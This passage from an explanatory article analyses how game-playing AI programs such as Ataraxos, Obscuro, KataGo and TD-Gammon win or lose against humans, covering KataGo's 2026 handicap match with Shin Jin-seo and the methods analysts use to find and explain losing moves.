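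At least one of the draws was probably not a failure either. Players noticed that Ataraxos accepts a draw in the opening more readily than humans do when trying to make progress has a negative expected value. It did so in game 11. The website that hosted the match declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle, so a player can wait if every attack looks unfavourable. A draw is better than a losing attack, so waiting was the right choice in game 11 if the program's estimates were accurate.

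The researchers also tested Ataraxos at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with fewer pieces. The first three series used only its networks, without search, because the belief network was still in training. Niemeijer then played a second series against the program with search:

| Opponent | Version of Ataraxos | Wins for Ataraxos | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world | Without search | 29 | 4 | 17 |
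| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Without search | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Without search | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | With search | 31 | 5 | 14 |

Niemeijer scored 45% in his first series and 33% in his second, counting each draw as half a win. By the second series, he had already learned about the program's starting arrangements, which were the same in both versions, and its style of play, which was similar. He may have improved despite the lower score, but by less than the search improved the program.

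DeepNash won less often when its opponents knew they were playing a program. In 2022, it won 42 of 50 games on a website where its opponents didn't know. Sokota and colleagues point out that these players had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to a program, and didn't know they could safely exploit the same weakness again. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including losses to Niemeijer and most of the other highest-ranked players it faced. The championship players were also much stronger, so their knowledge alone can't explain the drop. At the 2025 championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games.

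### Obscuro and the risk of an unseen check

Fog of War chess uses ordinary chess pieces, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the enemy king and gets no warning when their king is under attack. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in August 2024. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varied skill.

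Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, often up to a million. It takes a random sample of a few hundred and builds a tree of possible moves from them. It searches for an equilibrium with a faster variant of the method Libratus used, expands the tree along likely lines of play, and repeats both steps until its time runs out. It then chooses among at most three moves.

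These steps involve several approximations that could lead to errors:

- **The sample:** Obscuro gives every possible position the same chance of selection, although the opponent's play makes some much more likely than others. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent would improve this.
- **The evaluation:** Where the search stops, Obscuro uses the chess engine Stockfish's estimate, which assumes that both players can see the whole board. It may therefore undervalue a well-hidden attack.
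- **What the players know:** To keep the tree small, the program drops any position if it knows that its opponent knows that it has ruled that position out. Such positions are usually irrelevant to the decision, but occasionally one matters.

Searching for longer helps Obscuro only a little. With 16 seconds a move, it scored 52.3% against a copy of itself with eight seconds. The small gain is consistent with part of the remaining error coming from these approximations, although chess programs also tend to gain less from each further doubling of their time.

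A sound mixed strategy can also cause a loss. In some openings, a queen can move to the edge of the board and attack the enemy king from a square the defender can't see. Guarding against this every time would waste a move whenever the queen was somewhere else, so Obscuro very occasionally leaves the king exposed, and even a player choosing moves at random could then capture it. Zhang and Sandholm note that an exact equilibrium player would also sometimes lose to a random player. In their test, Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against a random opponent, so the risk in practice was small.

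Obscuro, which was limited to randomising among three moves, scored 70.2% against a version that could randomise more freely. This suggests that many of the rarer moves in its computed strategies were poor. A human who learns from one game to the next might benefit if the limit makes Obscuro more predictable, but this test could not measure that because the other version didn't learn between games.

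Zhang and Sandholm published all three losses to players of varied skill and all 20 games against the top player. As with Ataraxos, the results aren't enough to tell bad decisions from reasonable risks. An analyst would first have to work out which positions were still possible at each move and how likely each one was.

### Did the humans improve during the matches?

If a program has a weakness that its opponents can learn to exploit, their results should improve during the match. The professionals beat Claudico, but their overall win does not show whether their play improved as the match went on. Against Libratus, they came close to drawing level in the first week and then fell much further behind. They may have found weaknesses early that the nightly repairs then removed. Luck could also have caused part of the early swing, and nobody could replay the match without the repairs to check.

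The evidence for improvement in Stratego is slight. Ataraxos won the first four games, and draws were more common in the second half of the match. But if the four draws had fallen at random among the 20 games, there would be a 29% chance of at least three coming in the last ten.

Obscuro's opponent played ten games on each of two days and could study the first ten overnight. He won four games in total. Three wins on the second day would be weak evidence that his study had helped, and even all four would fall on that day by chance about 4% of the time.

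Twenty games may be too few to find a weakness in a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock half the time will play it about ten times in 20 rounds. A program that plays the optimal equal mix will also play rock at least ten times in about 9% of 20-round matches, so an opponent could mistake one for the other. Niemeijer had more decisions to study, because a single game of Stratego can last hundreds of moves, but the same situation rarely comes up twice.

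One top Generals.io player played 256 games against the agent that Straka and colleagues built and still lost most of them. This is stronger evidence than 20 games can give that the agent has no easily learned weakness, but its strength depends on how hard the player was looking for one.

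## Can a machine that has fallen behind come back?

Strong programs are seldom behind against humans, so most matches provide little evidence of how well they can provoke the mistakes they need to come back. Handicap games are the main exception. In Seoul, KataGo began each game against Shin Jin-seo about 18 points behind and overcame that deficit once.

### Why a losing program may not set hard problems

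A program that maximises its chance of winning against an equally strong opponent has no reason to prefer a tricky move in a lost position. Suppose it can choose between a quiet move and a move that starts a complicated fight. The fight has only one correct answer, which the program's own search finds easily. Its estimates might then compare with its real chances like this:

| Move | Value estimate, if the opponent finds every answer | Real chance against a human |
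|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 1% | 1% |
| Complicated fight | 1% | 20% |

The 20% figure assumes that the human misses the answer about 19% of the time and that the program then wins. The program's own estimates for the moves are equal, so tiny errors in them decide which one it plays. If the network happens to rate the quiet move at 1.1%, the program plays it and gives up most of its chance of winning.

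The difference grows over a whole game. If the program could set five such problems, and lost nothing when the human solved one, the human would make at least one mistake about 65% of the time (1 − 0.81^5).

A tricky move usually lowers a program's chances if the opponent answers it correctly. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of winning if it plays quietly, and a tricky move would reduce this to 2% after the correct answer but raise it to 90% after a wrong one. The move is worth playing if the opponent answers wrongly more than about 3.4% of the time. If the program instead had a 45% chance, and the correct answer would reduce it to 30% while a wrong one would still raise it to 90%, the opponent would have to answer wrongly more than 25% of the time. A program should therefore take more risks when it is far behind, but it can only weigh them if it can estimate how often its opponent errs.

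### Playing for points

A program that is far behind also has trouble telling good moves from bad ones, because all of its value estimates are close to zero. The designers of SAI, a Go program, modelled the chance of winning with this curve:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the program's expected lead in points, and x is the number of bonus points added to its score. β measures how much each point matters, and it tends to rise towards the end of a game, when fewer points remain in doubt. If β is 0.25, a lead of 18.5 points gives a 99% chance of winning, which matches the figures broadcast at the start of the games in Seoul.

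With the same β, a program that is 18 points behind has a 1.1% chance of winning. A careless move that loses another point reduces this to 0.9%, and a value network may not be precise enough to detect the difference. But if the program adds 15 points to its own score when it evaluates positions, the two positions score 32% and 27%, so the careless move is easy to reject.

The score term in KataGo's objective has a similar effect because it rewards reducing the margin even when the program's estimated chance of winning is low. This is useful in a handicap game because the opponent's small mistakes add up. An opponent who gives away an average of 0.15 points a move will lose 18 points in 120 moves.

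But the score term can also steer the program away from the complicated fight in the first example. If the program predicts that the opponent will answer correctly, it rates both moves at 1%, and the score term favours the quiet move because the fight will probably lose a few points. Playing for points helps a program profit from mistakes the opponent makes anyway, but does much less to provoke new ones.

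### Expecting a weaker opponent

A network trained only on even games rarely encounters a position with one side 18 points behind on an almost empty board. KataGo's self-play therefore includes some handicap games. These have a limited effect on their own, because the side giving the handicap loses nearly every game against an equally strong copy of itself, and the network learns mainly that such positions are lost.

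In some of KataGo's training games, one side gets more search visits than the other, and the network receives the ratio of visits as an input. The side with more visits can win from behind, so the network learns which positions are hard for a weaker player.

Before a match, the operator can set KataGo's "playout doubling advantage" so that it evaluates positions as if it searches more than its opponent. A setting of 1 means twice as many visits, and 3 means eight times as many. The value estimates then allow for some later mistakes by the opponent, so KataGo may rate a complicated fight above a quiet move.

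The setting is only a rough substitute for a model of a human player. A copy of KataGo with fewer visits doesn't make the same mistakes as a professional, and if the setting exaggerates the opponent's weakness, the program will lose points by setting traps that the professional sees through. Still, KataGo soon gained a good reputation for handicap play. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's designer David Wu worked, describes it as one of the more popular programs online for such games.

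### Chess engines that start a piece down

Chess handicaps are called odds, and the stronger side starts without a piece. Many chess engines have a setting for weaker opponents, called contempt, that makes a draw worth less than half a win. If a draw counts as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the engine will avoid repeating moves in a position it rates at 0.45. This is sensible against a weaker player, because the engine's real chances are better than 0.45. But contempt doesn't identify the positions a human would find difficult, and it has little effect when the engine is a queen down and has no draw available.

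Developers have also trained networks for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to play without a knight, a rook or the queen. Players who have faced these networks online describe traps that only a precise reply several moves deep can refute. An ordinary engine would reject such a trap as soon as it found that reply.

Some players also say that the network easily beats grandmasters when it plays without a knight. These claims are informal and leave out the time limits and full scores, so they are weak evidence of how large a handicap a grandmaster needs. Time limits matter a great deal because a human with only a few seconds per move is much more likely to miss a deep reply.

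### The conditions in Seoul

The match between KataGo and Shin is better documented, although the reports conflict on several points. Tygem, an online Go platform, ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards in parallel, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. Shin had five hours per game, then a single overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Korea JoongAng Daily writes that it could reportedly weigh 26,000 variations in that time.

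Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. This is plausible, but it rests on one report, which also lists 299 moves for game two, while the other reports list 290.

If it is true, Shin had far more thinking time than KataGo. Game two lasted about four hours and 50 minutes, of which KataGo used at most 48 minutes for its 145 moves and Shin had the other four hours. KataGo could have prepared replies during Shin's turns, although much of that effort would have gone to moves Shin didn't play.

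The reports on the hardware don't specify which of KataGo's networks Tygem used, or whether Tygem set the program to play as if its opponent were weaker. Without these details, it is hard to know whether the two defeats show the limits of KataGo or only of Tygem's setup.

| Game | Result | Moves | Shin's lowest reported chance of winning | Points KataGo gained from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
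| 1 (17 July) | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | Near zero | About 47 |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 89% | 14 |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 95% or 99% | 7 |

The last column compares the final margin with Shin's estimated lead of 18.5 points at the start. The figure for game one is inflated because it includes a long stretch after Shin's position had collapsed.

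### Game one: KataGo overturns the lead

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo, playing White, moved first because Shin's two handicap stones were already on the board. On its second move, it approached Shin's stone in the upper-right corner from three spaces away, an unusual distance. Shin said the move may have been about a one-point mistake but made a month of preparation useless, according to Son Min-ho, who covered the match for Korea JoongAng Daily. Hong Min-pyo, the national team coach, said while commentating on television that he had never seen such a move, according to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*.

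A program set to assume a weaker opponent might sacrifice a point to surprise that opponent. But KataGo may have rated the move as highly as the usual ones, and the one-point loss was only Shin's estimate.

Accounts of the turning point differ. Segye Ilbo reports that Shin was ahead until a mistake at move 90 made the game roughly even. He sensed this and tried to surround a large group of White stones with move 102, but the group escaped and his chances collapsed. Son puts the turning point at move 103 and attributes that move to Shin. Since Shin made the even-numbered moves, 102 was probably his attack and 103 was KataGo's reply.

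Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* instead reports that the game turned sharply from about move 70. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* blames a miscalculation in the lower right, where, by Son's account, KataGo captured five stones after the swing. The lead may have shrunk over several dozen moves and then disappeared in one connected fight. Either way, KataGo could not have overturned an 18-point lead without serious errors by Shin.

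Shin started a ko fight at the top of the board but fell further behind. He resigned 28.8 points behind with one hour and 51 minutes left, so a lack of time did not cause his loss. He may have played on for so long partly because of a special rule. According to Segye Ilbo, a player could resign only after two-thirds of the time had passed, and only if he had lost a large group or was at least 30 points behind. By Son's figures, Shin had used only 63% of his own time, so Segye Ilbo may have simplified the rule.

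The comeback was much less surprising than the initial 99% value estimate suggests, because KataGo's earlier practice games were a better guide to its chances. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) notes that KataGo had won many of these games against professionals who had a two-stone handicap, and that some professionals had lost even with four stones.

### Game two: Shin shrinks the board

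Two days later, Shin steered the opening into a long joseki, a standard sequence of moves in one corner. International Business Times reports that its 53 moves settled about a quarter of the board in roughly five minutes. Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting the sequence, but International Business Times describes Shin as choosing a more complex variation than he needed. Shin said afterwards that his plan for the opening had worked.

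A memorised sequence helps the player who is ahead because it uses up part of the game without giving him a chance to go wrong. Shin lost 14 points of his lead in this game. If he lost none of them in the joseki, he lost them over his other 119 moves, or about 0.12 points a move. At that rate, he would have lost another three points, most of his final margin, if he had played his 26 joseki moves without preparation. This is a rough estimate, since mistakes aren't evenly spread through a game.

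The main fight was in the centre, where Shin cut White's large group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cut at move 102, and Kyunghyang Shinmun at move 160. The later number seems more likely, because International Business Times says Shin held his lead past move 150 before it mentions the cut. His failed attack in game one also came at move 102, so someone may have confused the two. Shin said he checked the clock first and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time.

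KataGo's counterattack lowered Shin's estimated chance of winning to 89%, and he said later that he briefly thought he might lose. At moves 197 and 199, KataGo complicated the central fight further. Shin gave up three stones there to simplify the position and held on to win by 4.5 points.

Seoul Shinmun puts Shin's chances of winning at 98% or more for most of the game, even though he lost about three-quarters of his lead. A small lead late in a game can be as safe as a large one at the start, because few points remain in doubt. If KataGo had played only for the chance of winning, its estimate of that chance would hardly have changed as it gained 14 points.

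### Game three: no way back

KataGo opened the third game differently, on a point nearer the edge of the upper-left corner. Randomness in its play or different settings could have caused the change. Shin thought for 2 minutes and 25 seconds before he replied in the lower right. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he said another reply had always led to similar games in practice, with very good results for him, but he wanted to try a new path.

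In Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, the commentator Park Jung-sang said that Shin knowingly accepted a slight loss in the upper right to reduce the complications. On the earlier curve with β at 0.25, cutting a lead from 18.5 points to 17.5 lowers the chance of winning only from 99.0% to 98.8%, so it is worth giving up a point to avoid a fight that could lose 20.

By about move 80, Shin had a huge framework of stones from the top of the board to the centre. He counted the score several times to check that he was still ahead. Segye Ilbo and Kyunghyang Shinmun report that his chances of winning stayed at 99% throughout, whereas The Korea Times says only that they never fell below 95%. The game was never close by either figure, and the sources may have used different analysis programs.

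Shin said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) that it had been very hard to abandon his own style and play defensively just to win. Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) describes him as returning to his own Go after the first defeat. Both accounts may be partly right, because he stopped copying moves that programs recommend but also fought less than he usually does.

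### Does KataGo take risks when it is behind?

After the match, Shin said that AI's weakness was being too perfect, and that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks". The Korean word that Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes, *seungbusu*, means a bold move on which a player stakes the game, so "desperate" may be slightly too strong.

His remark is compatible with KataGo's comeback in game one, because KataGo did not need a gamble to win. It gave up perhaps one point with its unusual approach in the opening. Shin then lost much of his lead and gambled the game on trying to surround the large White group at move 102.

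In game two, KataGo made the position more complicated while it was losing. But it may have played moves 197 and 199 because they gained the most points, regardless of how hard they were for a human. To find out, someone would need to run the same network with the same settings and compare these moves with the alternatives it rejected.

Game three supports Shin's remark best. He gave up only seven points over 110 moves, or about 0.06 a move. At that rate, KataGo would have needed about 290 moves from Shin to erase his lead, far more than a game normally has. Waiting for small mistakes could no longer work, and losing by more points would have been no worse than losing by fewer, so KataGo should have played almost any risky move that had a real chance of drawing a large mistake from Shin.

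KataGo may not have had such a move. Shin had kept his position simple and solid, partly to prevent one. Steady play had also worked well against other professionals, who presumably lost more points per move than Shin did in game three. If Tygem had set KataGo to play as if its opponent were much weaker, it might have caught Shin in more traps, or it might have lost by a larger margin. Three games with unknown settings are not enough to show which would have happened.

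Shin applied the same reasoning to himself. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that protecting a lead would not be enough in an even game, and that he would have to return to his fighting style and create complications. He would then depend on his opponent making mistakes.

### Starting behind and falling behind

KataGo's comeback in game one is weak evidence of how well a program recovers from its own mistakes, because a handicap puts a program behind without any error. Its value estimates can be accurate from the first move, almost the whole board is still open, and the opponent is weaker, which is why he needs the extra stones.

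A program that has misjudged a position may still calculate that it is likely to win, as AlphaGo did for several turns after move 79 in its fourth game against Lee. Methods that give a program bonus points or make it take more risks when it calculates that it is behind would not have helped during those turns, because AlphaGo still calculated that it was ahead.

The misjudgment can also persist after the position has become hopeless. In a game shown in *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo missed a type of danger that a beginner might notice, which is a known weakness of the program. After that mistake at move 189, it was too far behind to come back in the remaining 109 moves, even by setting harder problems for its opponent.

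A program that has fallen behind is more likely to recover if its evaluation is sound and its search can find the saving moves. In game five of the 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue's search found a perpetual check.

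## How do analysts find the move that lost the game?

To explain a defeat, an analyst has to find the decision that lost the game and then work out why the program made it. Logs, stronger engines and exact solutions help find the decision, but working out the cause usually takes experiments on the program.

### The program's own log

A log typically contains the value estimate for each turn, the number of times the search visited each move, and the line of play it predicted. An analyst checks each turn for a place where the opponent left the predicted line and the estimate then fell.

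Logs are most useful for finding bugs because the analyst can compare the move the search selected with the move the program played. This comparison exposes errors like Deep Blue's pointless rook move in 1997.

A program's log of its estimated chances of winning is weak evidence about its judgement, because the log can't show an error that the program missed, such as AlphaGo's mistake against Lee Sedol. In games with dice or cards, luck also changes the estimate, so it can drop suddenly even when neither side has made an error.

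### Re-analysis by a stronger engine

An analyst can give each position to a stronger engine, or to the same engine with more time. The engine estimates the value of its best move and of the move actually played, and the difference is the size of the error. If the best move gives an estimated 62% chance of winning and the program's move gives 45%, the program lost 17 percentage points. Analysts often work backwards from the end of the game, where the result is clearest.

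Comparing two moves in the same position is usually safer than comparing estimates from one turn to the next. Tesauro (1995) explains why in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network that learned by self-play. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on smaller differences. It still chose good moves because the positions it compared were very similar, and the network made nearly the same error in all of them. For example, if two moves are really worth 0.20 and 0.16 points, the network might rate them at 0.32 and 0.28 and still rank them correctly.

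An engine's errors don't cancel out if only one of the moves being compared leads into a blind spot, and a stronger engine may have the same blind spot as the program whose moves it is evaluating. Suppose two engines each misjudge one position in 20. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one position in 400. If they trained on similar games and misjudge the same positions, both will be wrong in one in 20, and their agreement adds no evidence. Checking a move with engines of different designs is therefore more reliable than checking it with two versions of the same engine.

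Even a much stronger engine may not settle the matter, as with the final position of Kasparov's second game against Deep Blue in 1997.

### Exact solutions

A solver finds the true result of a position by working through every line of play that matters. Kong and colleagues used one to judge AlphaZero-style programs at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-column, six-row grid and try to line up four. The solver scores a win as (43 − m)/2, where m is the number of discs on the board just before the winning disc. A win with 21 discs already on the board scores 11, and a win with 25 scores 9. Draws score 0, and losses get negative scores.

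The sign of the score matters more than its size for finding a blunder. A move that lowers the score from 11 to 9 only delays the win, but one that lowers it from 2 to 0 gives up the win. Counting every departure from the solver's top move can therefore overstate the number of serious errors.

The researchers also used Chomp, where players take turns removing a square along with all the squares below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that doesn't belong to any position reachable in one move. With only the losing square left, the number is 0. With two squares left, the player to move can leave just the losing square, so the number is 1. A position with the number 0 is lost for the player to move, so a winning player must leave the opponent a 0 every time, and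 any other move is a blunder.

To find the move that lost the game, an analyst has to look for the last move that changed the result, which isn't necessarily the first error. The standard AlphaZero-style program made its first error on the opening move in all 60 self-play games on each of two large rectangular boards. In one of the Connect Four games, mistakes by both sides repeatedly moved the score between winning, drawn and losing.

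Exact solutions exist only for small games and for the final stages of larger ones. GNU Backgammon, for example, has a database that gives the exact chance of winning in some endgames. Such databases can contain errors, as Chinook's did.

### Rollouts in backgammon

In backgammon, a player can make the correct move and still lose because of a bad roll of the dice. Each player moves 15 checkers around the board and then off it, and the first to remove them all wins. A normal win is worth one point, a gammon is worth two, and a rare type of win is worth three. A gammon is a win before the opponent has removed any checkers. A position's equity is the average number of points a player can expect from it.

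Analysts estimate equity with rollouts. They set up the position after each candidate move, and a program plays both sides to the end of the game several thousand times with different dice rolls. The move with the highest average result is probably the best, and the difference in averages measures how much equity a player loses by choosing another.

The more games a rollout includes, the smaller the errors it can detect. Suppose the results of single games have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The average of 2,500 games then has a standard error of 0.026 points (1.3/√2,500), and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.037 points. This is precise enough to detect a mistake of 0.1 points but not one of 0.01.

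A rollout needs far fewer games if each one is corrected for lucky dice. According to a summary of David Montgomery's article in the online index *Backgammon Articles*, 100 corrected games might be as accurate as 2,500 ordinary ones.

Rollouts can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a move that three world-class commentators approved. Tesauro reports that another move scored nearly a tenth of a point better in a long rollout by TD-Gammon.

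### What rollouts showed about TD-Gammon's matches

Tesauro later used rollouts to judge the moves in TD-Gammon's matches separately from the results. The table gives the average number of points each side lost per game through errors in moving its checkers:

| Match | TD-Gammon's result | Cost of TD-Gammon's errors | Cost of the human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Robertie, 1993, 40 games | Lost by 1 point | 0.163 | 0.188 |
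| Malcolm Davis, 1998, 100 games | Lost by 8 points | 0.050 | 0.183 |

TD-Gammon moved its checkers better than both opponents but lost both matches. Against Davis, its better moves were worth about 13 points over 100 games, but it lost 32 points in a single game after a bad decision to double the stakes.

Tesauro also used rollouts to analyze the doubling decisions. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, quotes his conclusion that the last version of TD-Gammon had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling.

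The doubling results are less certain because rollouts depend on the program that plays them. If that program handles a type of position badly, it will tend to underrate moves that lead there. Tesauro says experts trusted even intermediate-level programs to compare moves in most normal positions, but trusted them less on doubling. According to GNU Backgammon's manual, rollouts that stop before the end of the game are likewise better at comparing two moves than at measuring the value of one position.

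The difference matters because a player offered a double has to judge the position itself. Refusing loses one point at the current stake, while accepting doubles the stake. If we ignore the value of controlling the next double, the player should accept when the equity is better than −0.5. Suppose the true equity is −0.55 but the program estimates −0.45, an error that has little effect on its choice of moves. It will accept and lose 1.10 points on average, instead of the one point it would lose by refusing.

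Jay Scott's survey *the neural net backgammon programs* reports that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in some types of position because it underestimated its chance of losing a gammon.

### Luck-adjusted scoring in poker

In poker, luck comes from the program's own choices as well as the cards, because a good strategy chooses some actions at random. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that corrects a program's score for both. For each card dealt and each random choice by the program, the analyst adds a correction:

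correction = average estimated value of all the possible outcomes − estimated value of the outcome that occurred

In an invented game, the program has a 25% chance of a good card, worth an estimated 60 chips, and a 75% chance of a bad one, worth −10. The average is 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 chips. If the good card comes, the correction is 7.5 − 60, or −52.5, which removes the estimated benefit of the lucky card.

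With the good card, the program bets 80% of the time (estimated value 70) and checks, or declines to bet, 20% of the time (estimated value 20), for a weighted average of 60. If it happens to check, the correction is 60 − 20 = +40, because the random choice selected the less valuable action. With a bad card, the program always checks, so that choice needs no correction.

| Hand | Actual result | Correction for the card | Correction for the action | Adjusted result |
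|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good card, program checks | +30 | −52.5 | +40 | +17.5 |
| Bad card, program checks | −20 | +17.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The two actual results differ by 50 chips, but the adjusted ones differ by only 20. Because the adjusted results vary less from hand to hand, the analyst needs fewer hands to estimate how good the program is.

Poor estimates leave more luck in the score, but the corrections still don't favour either side. Suppose the analyst wrongly values the good card at 100. The average becomes 17.5, and the corrections are −82.5 for the good card and +27.5 for the bad one. Over many hands, they still average zero (0.25 × −82.5 + 0.75 × 27.5).

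The full method also considers the other private cards the program could have held. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so the analyst can average the results across all the possible hands. Each result is weighted by how likely the program was to hold that hand and play it as it did.

Burch and colleagues found that the method can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) tested it on a million hands that a simple poker program played against itself, and the standard deviation fell by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this reduction also cuts it to about a tenth (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

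Needing fewer hands matters when people have to play them. Claudico lost heavily over 80,000 hands in 2015, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to Burch and colleagues. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that researchers have since used this family of methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

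The method requires the exact probabilities behind the program's choices. It can't correct for the luck in the humans' choices because their probabilities are unknown. It also measures a program's average play, so an analyst looking for a particular bad decision still has to compare the alternatives in that hand.

### Replay experiments

After finding the losing move, an analyst can look for its cause by rerunning the program on the same position under different conditions, such as with more visits. If the program then finds the correct move, the original search was too short. Chinook's losing move in game five against Tinsley was this kind of error.

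Tesauro explained TD-Gammon's technical endgame errors in a similar way. In 1995, the program searched two steps ahead, covering its own move and the opponent's reply. He thought a third step would remove many of these errors, which suggests that limited search was the main cause.

Tesauro and Gregory Galperin later had the program sample many continuations of each move, which cut its error rate by a factor of four to six, according to the textbook chapter. This improvement is harder to interpret because playing a continuation to the end replaces the network's estimate with an actual result, which can correct a bad evaluation as well as a shallow search.

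The other main option is to play the correct move and let the program search from there. If it now rates the position correctly, it could judge the position but had searched the move leading to it too little. If the estimate is still wrong, the evaluation is probably at fault.

These experiments fit into a longer procedure:

1. Compare the move the search selected with the move the program played. If they differ, look for a bug.
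2. Use an exact solution, or several engines of different designs, to find the last move that changed the result and a correct alternative. In a game of chance, use rollouts to find the most costly decision.
3. Run the program on that position several times with the match settings. If it often chooses correctly, chance or a timing problem may have caused the error.
4. Give it ten times as many visits. If it now chooses correctly, the original search was too short.
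5. Otherwise, force the correct move and search again. Do the same with the losing move and the opponent's best reply. If the estimates are now right, the search had neglected these moves.
6. If the estimates are still wrong, continue along the correct line one move at a time until they change. The program misjudges the positions before that point.

Suppose a program loses a board game after choosing move A, and a solver shows that move B would have won. The log confirms that the search selected A. The remaining steps give these invented results:

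| Experiment | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 10,000 | Plays A, rated 64%; B gets one visit, rated 55% |
| 20 repeats | 10,000 each | Plays A every time |
| More search | 100,000 | Plays A, rated 64%; B still has one visit |
| Force B | 10,000 | Rates B at 86% |
| Force A and the opponent's winning reply | 10,000 | Rates the program's chances at 18% |

The repeats make a random fault unlikely. The main failure was in the search, because the program rates B as good once the analyst forces it, and rates A as bad once the opponent's reply is on the board. Without these two tests, the search with 100,000 visits would suggest a bad evaluation, because ten times as many visits changed nothing.

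B's low prior explains why extra visits didn't help. If the policy network gave B a prior of 0.02% and A one of 60%, AlphaGo's formula, with its exploration constant set to 1, would not give B a second visit until the search had made about 820,000 visits in total. An analyst who stopped the search at 100,000 visits would blame the wrong part of the program.

Evaluation would have been the main problem if the program had still rated B at only 57% after the analyst forced that move, and the estimate had risen to 80% only eight moves further along the winning line. A search that reached the end of that line could have made up for the poor evaluation, so the same mistake can come from both poor evaluation and too little search.

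A replay's usefulness depends on how well the analyst knows the correct move. The analyst also needs the original network, settings and time limits. KataGo is free to download, but the reports on its match with Shin leave out settings needed for a replay. Outsiders can't rerun AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. Some faults, like Chinook's freeze, can't be reproduced at will.

### Looking inside the network

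A replay can show that a network misjudges a position, but not which features of the position it got wrong. Researchers can look for those features in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates between the input and the output. In a method called probing, they train a simple formula that uses the activations to predict a known fact about the position, such as whether a group of stones is in danger. If the formula works on new positions, the activations contain that information.

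A network may represent a threat in its activations but not use that information. To test this, researchers can change the relevant activations and see whether the program's move or value estimate changes. In principle, this test could distinguish a network that doesn't represent a threat from one that represents it but gives it too little weight.

In early work of this kind, Tesauro examined the weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) of an early version of TD-Gammon and found spatial patterns that roughly matched features a human programmer might have chosen. He also studied the order in which the network learned. It first gave each feature a fixed value, so holding a particular point was always equally good, and only later learned that this value depends on the other checkers. The 7 point, for instance, is useful for blocking early in the game but becomes a liability once the player's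 other checkers have come home. A network that hadn't learned this would keep overvaluing the point in the endgame.

More recently, Straka and colleagues analyzed the Generals.io agent in a similar way, but neither they nor Tesauro used such analysis to explain a particular loss to a human.

### Can a language model explain why it lost?

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives analysts reasons to doubt a large language model's own explanation of why it lost. The study examined four language-model agents that keep written lessons from earlier games and use them in later ones. The agents played Four in a Row (Connect Four), Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge.

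The agents often identified the right procedure but failed to carry it out. In its 50th game of Four in a Row, one agent predicted that its next disc would complete a vertical line of four and win. The move did not win, and the agent later lost the game. It was right to check for an immediate win, but it had worked out the resulting board incorrectly.

In Othello, players turn over opposing discs by trapping them between their own, and a player with no legal move has to pass. Late in its 50th game, another agent had two legal moves left and wrote that it should choose by working through specific sequences of moves instead of relying on general principles. It soon had to pass twice and lost 24–12. In the next game, it wrote that the key was to keep legal moves available, but it had to pass on the same two turns and lost 25–11.

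The agent's explanation after losing was that it had run out of moves. Guo and colleagues think this resulted from earlier decisions that had reduced its options. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on their reading of selected games. When the agent had only two moves to choose from, so few squares were empty that a solver could check both. If both lost, the losing move must have come earlier, as they suggest.

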